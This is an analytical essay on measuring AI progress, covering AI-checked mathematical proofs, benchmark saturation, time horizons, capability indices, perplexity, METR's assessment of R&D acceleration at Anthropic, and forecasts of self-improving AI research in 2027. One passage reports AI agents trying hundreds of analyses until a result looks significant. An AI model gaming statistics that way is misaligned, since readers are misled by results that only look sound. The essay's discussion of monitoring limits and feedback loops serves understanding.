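*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Measured by the number of papers, this one-day release would equal years of work by a large mathematics department.

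The same thing happened in economics, with worse results. An Economist article republished by Hindustan Times describes a University of Zurich project in which AI agents use public data to write studies of government policies. The project's researchers had an AI verifier check 1,000 of these papers, and it found errors in all of them and severe errors in 842. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by the five leading economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so their error rates can't be compared directly, but a raw count of papers would give an AI-written paper the same weight as one accepted by a leading journal.

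Writing a paper used to take months, so a finished paper meant somebody had thought the question worth the effort. That filter has weakened, and one leading journal will charge up to $500 per submission from 2027 to discourage hasty papers. AI agents can also try hundreds of ways to analyze the data until a result looks significant. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculated that readers would need about 7,000 robustness checks to guard against this, compared with 50 for a human author. Paper counts can't show how quickly economics is advancing now, even if they once did.

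### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. Their position governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

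A program that checks a proof's steps can't determine whether the formal statement being proved expresses the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, therefore tested whether the statement expressed the real hypothesis, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement instead of an easier one, and whether independent checkers accepted the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was in Mathlib before Alpöge began. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, reported that the proof passed all four tests.

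*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's own checker was still working through the exported proof on the evening of 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that it too had accepted the proof by the next day. A shared bug could in principle mislead all the checkers, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written checkers in several languages and that the same mistake is unlikely to appear in each. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent", according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

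The evidence behind other claims from the autumn varies a great deal.

| Claim | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean and several independent checkers accept the proof |
| The generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions | The same checks cover it |
| Still broader versions of the hypothesis | The checked proof does not cover them |
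| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the rest could contain errors |
| A forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics | OpenAI announced a solution in September |
| VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the difficulty of algebraic calculations | The newsletter thezvi credits Anthropic with a proof in one line and describes no check |

Official recognition is slower. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a tally based on its list would show no progress on this problem until 2028 at the earliest.

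The length of the proof turned out not to be a useful measure. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then three days later called this a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 without losing any of the main theorems. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* roughly converts that to under 1,300 pages.

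We also can't say how many years of earlier progress the proof of the Riemann hypothesis represents, because nobody has a measured trend to compare it with. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested a month before the proof that people and AI together might settle the hypothesis by 2050, and that some forecasters had expected it to stand until 2035. The proof came 24 years before Tao's date, but that gap measures how surprised a well-informed person should have been.

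Kuhn's standard still works here, since a problem that was open on 19 November had a machine-checked solution two days later. Whether this advanced mathematics as much as a human proof would have depends on what people want from mathematics. Number theorists had already proved many results by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions became theorems at once, without anyone having to understand the proof.

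Other benefits require people to understand the proof. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, expects a correct and understood proof to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has begun a written account with help from several AI systems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the account's second version as 265 pages long and still incomplete. Settled problems and understood ideas used to arrive together, because a person had to understand a proof to write it, but they now need to be counted separately.

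### How the replacement measures work

Because output responds late and papers are easy to produce, researchers increasingly measure the AI systems themselves. Five kinds of measure are in use.

| Measure | How researchers compute it | What one unit means | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Share of a fixed set of test questions solved | One percent of those questions | 100 percent, or less if some questions are faulty |
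| Time horizon | A curve fitted to success on tasks that people have timed | One more minute of skilled human work at a stated success rate | The longest tasks in the set |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A single score fitted to results on many benchmarks | A fixed change in the odds of success, on a benchmark of given steepness | When no benchmark separates the best models |
| Share of research that AI leads | AI-led work divided by all research work | One percent of the work | 100 percent |
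| Log-perplexity | Average error in predicting the next piece of text | One unit of average prediction error | An unknown floor above zero |

### Benchmarks that fill up

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. When it appeared in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 percent. Less than six months later, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The same model scored 99.9 percent that day with features OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory, so the 37-point difference came entirely from the software around the model.

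The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, lasted a little longer. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. A test with uncorrected errors can stop measuring progress at scores far below 100 percent, because even a perfect model loses marks when the answer key is wrong.

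A benchmark's maximum score also distorts how fast models appear to improve before they reach it. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical question rise tenfold every year, starting at 1 to 100. Its scores are then about 1, 9, 50, 91, 99 and 99.9 percent. The yearly gains are 8, 41, 41, 8 and 1 points, so steady improvement looks like acceleration followed by stagnation. A steep rise through the middle of the scale is therefore little evidence that progress has accelerated, and scores near the maximum are no evidence that it has stopped.

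### Reading a time horizon

METR built its time horizon to avoid a fixed ceiling of this kind. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and let an AI system attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve of this form:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50 percent. If k is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of four-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is four hours.

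The minutes measure how long a task takes a person, not how long it takes the AI system, which may finish in a fraction of the time. They also depend on which person is timed. An expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as a capable outsider, so the same AI system could have a horizon of one hour if the expert is timed and ten hours if the outsider is.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) misreads this scale. From a horizon that doubles every seven months, it concludes that AI becomes "over three times more capable each year", which would make it about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is right, since 12 months contain 1.7 doublings and 2^1.7 is about 3.3, but the 3.3 measures growth in task length, not capability. If the horizon doubles from 16 to 32 hours and k stays at 1, success rates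 change as follows.

| Length of task | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Success with a 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 89% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 33% |

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI systems may fail at a roughly constant rate per hour of task. On that model, cutting the chance of failure from 1 percent an hour to half a percent doubles the horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, from 69 to 138 hours. Nobody gets twice as many tasks done as a result. A user with one-hour tasks would hardly notice the improvement, except that the system fails half as often. It is fair to call the better system twice as reliable, but the longer horizon gives no reason to call it twice as intelligent or useful.

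A 5,000-fold increase is easier to understand in the original unit, task length. If GPT-4 could manage one-minute tasks at the chosen success rate, the 2030 system could manage tasks of 83 hours, or about two working weeks. That would be a very important change for employers, and they can judge it without any claim about total capability. However, O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not carry over to real work.

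The time-horizon measure also has an upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. Researchers estimate the horizon from a mix of successes and failures, and a system that solves nearly all the long tasks produces too few failures. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

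Time horizons measured on real work are much shorter. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He finds that estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from timing experts instead of outsiders, and part from test tasks being tidier than real ones. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own correction for unclear or impossible assignments.

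If the ratio between benchmark and workplace horizons stayed constant, both would grow at the same rate. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the growth rates differ. But researchers may give AI harder tasks of the same length as it improves, which would hold down the workplace figure. Rerunning a fixed sample of old assignments with each new model would separate the two effects.

### A scale without a zero

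Epoch AI's index avoids the ceiling of any single test by joining many of them. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Models can be placed on a common scale without all taking the same tests. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so the scale can continue after scores on the old one approach the maximum.

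The formula uses only the differences between C and D, so adding 100 to every C and D changes nothing. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is 1.3 times GPT-4's 125.8. If Epoch had chosen numbers 100 points lower, the scores would be 67 and 25.8, and the ratio would be 2.6. Ratios between scores therefore aren't meaningful, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

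Shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change the ratio between two slopes. If the best score first rose by 8 points a year and then by 16, the rate doubled, and that remains true if we subtract 100 from every score or multiply every score by 3. An acceleration factor on the ECI is therefore meaningful, although "33 percent more capable" is not. But the factor's meaning depends on accepting the ECI's formula, because a different curve between ability and score could stretch one part of the scale more than another and so change the ratio.

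People often convert the index into something more concrete. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, so steady progress on the index means exponential growth in the horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The rule is based on models whose horizons METR could measure, and Todd's estimate extends it beyond what METR's tasks can test. He also assumes that a point of AECI, which comes from Anthropic's own set of results, is equivalent to a point of ECI.

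### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work. The company used its own models to rate Claude's role, so an error in how Claude rates itself would affect the result.

AI's share of research work is more closely tied to how research gets done than a test score is, but it depends on what the company counts as work. Suppose researchers do 100 hours of work a week, and AI then runs another 100 hours' worth of experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. The AI share rises from zero to 50 percent, although people are still doing everything they did earlier. If the extra experiments are worthless, research hasn't sped up.

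Equal steps in the share can also have very unequal effects. If AI takes over part of the original work and finishes it instantly, the overall speed-up is 1/(1 − share), by Amdahl's law. A rise from 0 to 26 percent would make research at most 1.35 times as fast, while a rise from 73 to 99 percent would raise the limit from 3.7 to 100 times. Once the share reaches 100 percent it cannot rise further, even if the AI systems doing all the research then become ten times faster.

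### Pretraining perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't involve tasks at all. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and only afterwards teach it to follow instructions or reason at length. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

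log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Suppose the model gave probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent to three correct tokens. The three values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

On OpenAI's own collection of computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Readers can therefore use the scale to rank models, but not to predict which abilities will appear at the next score.

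Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company uses its own text and its own way of dividing it into tokens. If the errors on a file add up to 1,000, a model that splits the file into 1,250 tokens scores 0.80 and one that splits it into 1,000 scores 1.00, although both predicted the file equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Testing on the same text would help with the other difference. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, and it scored 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief still warned that the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports.

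A more serious weakness of perplexity is that it leaves out everything after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same. Judged by perplexity alone, AI made almost no progress between 2023 and late 2025. Yet in METR's table of January 2026, the 50 percent time horizon rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Most of that gain came after pretraining, largely from teaching models to reason step by step.

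No one knows where the scale ends, either. Even a perfect model could not predict every token, because programmers often have several reasonable ways to continue, so the scale has a floor above zero. OpenAI expects smaller gains to represent larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor, but the size of a leap depends on where the floor is. The drop from 0.99 to 0.91 was 0.08, and the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 was 0.15, or 1.9 times as large. If the floor is 0.50, the later drop closed 37 percent of the remaining gap. If the floor is 0.65, it closed 58 percent. On a logarithmic scale of the distance to the floor, the later drop was about 2.6 times as large as the earlier one with a floor of 0.50 and 3.2 times as large with a floor of 0.65.

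Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go beyond a certain score until they can monitor AI systems better. A limit on perplexity alone would leave them free to improve their models after pretraining, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He allows for other measurements too, and a time horizon could cover those improvements, but only if METR or someone else pays for tasks much longer than 16 hours.

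## Testing whether AI development has sped up

AI development is one of the few fields with enough recent measurements to test for an acceleration. One test compares how fast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose in different periods. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year and an acceleration factor of 1.9.

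Anyone who repeats the test on other data has to take the same steps:

1. Choose the measure, and check that equal steps on it mean roughly the same thing early and late.
2. Choose the baseline period.
3. Choose the models: one company's or everyone's, and released models only or internal ones as well.
4. Fit a slope to each period, divide the later slope by the earlier one, and state the margin of error.
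5. Ask what caused the change.

### Baselines and sets of models

Epoch later estimated, with data up to September 2026, that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Whether the index shows acceleration therefore depends on the baseline, because the best score is rising almost twice as fast as it did before April 2024 but has not sped up since late 2024.

The break of 2024 also came before AI systems did much AI research, so something else probably caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, found a similar break in the task lengths that METR measures, which grew about threefold a year until 2024 and about tenfold a year after that. The post links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model practise tasks and reward it for success. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share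 of computing power.

Shifting computing power to reinforcement learning produces several years of unusually fast progress and then stops helping. If a developer's total computing power for training grows 4.5-fold a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1 to 10 percent in one year, the computing power used for reinforcement learning grows 45-fold. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the total, the developer can double that share one last time by dropping all other training. After that, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch's index had shown no such slowdown by September 2026.

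Progress can appear to accelerate just because of which models are included. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up.

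Looking at a single company avoids this problem, but a company can also speed up just by catching up with the leader. If every company gains 15 points a year, one that trails the leader by 5 has to gain 20 to draw level within a year. Its rate of progress rises by a third, while the best available AI improves no faster than before. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record was this kind of catching up.

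### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed test so far, but it covers only Anthropic. METR's staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

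Anthropic's scores on AECI, its own version of the index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged overall that progress had about doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but its staff would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's range is wider because it includes doubts about the index itself, which a confidence interval for the slope does not cover.

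METR's baseline begins just before Epoch's faster period, so the two 1.9-fold speedups may compound. If Anthropic's models followed the general trend until October 2025, and if the two indices rise in parallel, they would now be improving about 3.6 times as fast (1.9 × 1.9) as the field did before 2024. The best released models from all companies show only the earlier speedup.

Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic had better models than the public could use. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that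 Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the old rate then resumed. The unreleased models weaken that argument because they lie on the steeper line.

A test that mixes internal and released models works only if the analyst dates every model the same way. Suppose a company gains 10 points a year and always releases a model four months after finishing it. If the analyst dates the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the last year seems to contain sixteen months of progress, or 1.33 times the actual rate.

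METR gave two other reasons its figure could be too high. AECI covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, or the company may have understated it, as Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If the true earlier rate was a quarter higher than recorded, the factor of 1.9 falls to 1.5.

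### How far to trust a redacted report

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

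METR's independence therefore matters. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its researchers disagreed about the size of the acceleration. According to thezvi, they also had not expected to find a large one, which makes a wishful reading of the data less likely.

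Anthropic's statements moved in the same direction as METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just under 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

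That threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this claim on its expectations for future models, while its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that model does not meet the threshold. The filing is evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it adds no new measurement of the pace of progress.

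### What caused the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration comes from AI. Rodriguez summarises the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*: hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but could not have sustained it for so long. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80 percent estimate, so outsiders have less reason to rely on it than on METR's other main findings.

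Even the meaning of the percentage is uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the added 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. If the effects of the causes multiply instead of adding up, the figure is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses 1.7.

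According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff while its computing power for training grows at the usual rate. Imas and Garicano also leave open how much of the gain came from AI, and some of the spending may pay for AI agents that do research. Separating the effect of spending from the effect of AI therefore requires deciding whether a million dollars' worth of AI agents counts as more spending or as automation.

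### Cotra's labour uplift of ten

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress also depends on things other than their work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates a labour uplift of about 10 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). This means that, without AI, people would have to work ten times as fast to achieve what they achieve now.

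Cotra starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software, which researchers improve. The growth rates of the two therefore add. If each supplied half of the old growth and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate (half of 3 plus half of 1). If software supplied two thirds of the old growth, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

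Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If experiments grow no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so between 4- and 9-fold.

The last step allows for fishing-out, the growing difficulty of research as a field advances. A team that works at double speed for six months reaches problems six months early, before it has the extra people and computing power it would otherwise have had for them. AI has to make up for that shortfall too. If total research input had been growing by 50 percent a year, the required uplift would rise from 4 to 6 after six months at double speed, and from 9 to about 20 after six months at triple speed. Cotra's figure of 10, which she calls very uncertain, lies between 6 and 20.

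The result depends most on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. The table shows the results with other weights, without the allowance for fishing-out.

| Assumption | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour has 70 percent of the weight | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Labour has 30 percent of the weight | 10 | 39 |
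| Equal weights, and labour substitutes poorly for experiments (σ = 0.5) | no finite amount is enough | impossible |

The last row uses the weak-link formula, which caps the gain at 2 when half of the work does not speed up. If this formula describes AI research, AI labour alone cannot have caused the acceleration that METR found. Either experiments also became more plentiful or more informative, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes. If METR's explanation is right, that is evidence that experiments limit progress less than the weak-link argument suggests.

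Cotra notes that her figure matches informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift from the newest internal model at about 12, roughly double what they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed to research showing that people judge such things badly.

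This is difficult partly because respondents may be answering different questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a true uplift of 4 as one where the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The April 2026 post describes an uplift that large as very unlikely. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures can differ because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and such tasks are usually worth less.

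The amount of code written gives a partial check that does not depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a more than twofold uplift, if a line of code is worth as much as before. In a simple version of the argument, coding makes up a third of a researcher's work and the rest does not speed up, so eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. If AI uses more code to do the same thing, the true figure is lower. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa.

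Cotra's formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a pace from an uplift. The table assumes that the weights are equal, that software supplied half of the old growth, and that ideas do not get harder to find.

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kwa's lower limit, spring 2026 | 1.2 |
| 4 | The claim that Redwood Research doubted, April 2026 | 1.5 |
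| 6 | Staff polls about Mythos 5 | 1.7 |
| 12 | Staff polls about the newest internal model, October 2026 | 2.2 |

A large error in the estimated uplift produces a smaller error in the estimated overall pace. If the staff exaggerated their uplift threefold in October, the overall pace would still be 1.5 times the old one. The polls are therefore consistent with a real acceleration, but with almost any size of acceleration that METR considered possible.

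### When a speed-up compounds

A company that develops AI twice as fast sooner gets AI systems that are better at research, and these may speed up development again. This loop gains strength only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the speed of the systems doing it, the same condition that applied to Yudkowsky's series of self-designing computers. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth express this condition using a ratio, often called r, which is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. If AI systems do all the research and r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating.

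To see why, suppose that software becomes twice as efficient, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and the AI workforce does that research twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 2, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before. At r = 1, the doubling time stays the same, and below 1 it gets longer.

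The main objection is that doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips does not double the computing power for their experiments. If experiments carry half of the weight, as in Cotra's formula, doubling the workforce multiplies research input by only √2, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. The table shows how many months each of the first four doublings would take.

| r | AI researchers are all that matters | Experiments count for half, on a fixed stock of chips |
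|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 12, 23, 44, 83 |

Better software also lets many experiments run on fewer chips, which weakens the objection. If a test that needed 1,000 chips now needs 500, a laboratory can run two at once. This helps less with experiments that have to be as large as the newest model, because developers usually use efficiency gains to make that model better instead of cheaper. Companies also keep buying more chips, so the stock is not fixed.

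METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information, and it was not confident in its current view. The public evidence doesn't give a value for r. Estimating it would require measuring how much research input rose at Anthropic and how much software efficiency rose in response, and tracking both long enough to see the difficulty increase.

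Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. In July 2026, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote about the economics of this feedback loop and left open whether it is strong enough to sustain itself. METR's figures can't be used to settle this. The line on Anthropic's index became about twice as steep in October 2025, but a constant speed-up would also produce a single change of slope.

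### Forecasts for 2027 and the record from real work

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

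| What they extended | Result |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Their own model, limited to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

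The dates agree more closely than the evidence behind them justifies. Most of the methods use data from the same company, and several start from METR's estimate or the staff polls. When the group also required its model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, its forecast moved later, because runs that match both values tend to grow more slowly.

Forecasts of the share of research that AI automates depend heavily on the choice of curve. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which Claude had not reached in any measured area by August 2026. Claude "led" under 1 percent of research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. A straight line through those shares reaches 51 percent by February 2027. If the odds keep multiplying at the same rate instead, the share reaches at least 92 percent by then.

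Even on its most aggressive settings, the group's model had given a chance of less than 4 percent to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. How far METR's report should move someone who had accepted that figure depends largely on how often METR would report a doubled pace when the speed-up was not real. If METR would report a doubled pace half of the time when the speed-up was real and 10 percent of the time when it was not, the chance rises from 4 to 17 percent. If the error rate is 1 percent instead of 10, the chance rises to 68 percent. A reader who cannot see the evidence has to guess this error rate, and the guess affects the result more than anything in the model does.

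Naam argues that such forecasts do not match records of real work. OpenAI has published monthly figures on how often its AI completes research tasks of various lengths. By Naam's reading, the length of task the AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. He calculates that this length was about 16 minutes and that the scenario overestimated it more than a hundredfold.

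A constant gap between tests and real work would only delay AI's progress at real work. The 33-fold gap that Naam finds at OpenAI is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, which is long enough to matter for a forecast about 2027. At that rate, a horizon at work of 16 minutes in October 2026 would reach a 40-hour working week, at the same success rate, in about March 2029. If it doubled only every eight months, the date would be about August 2031.

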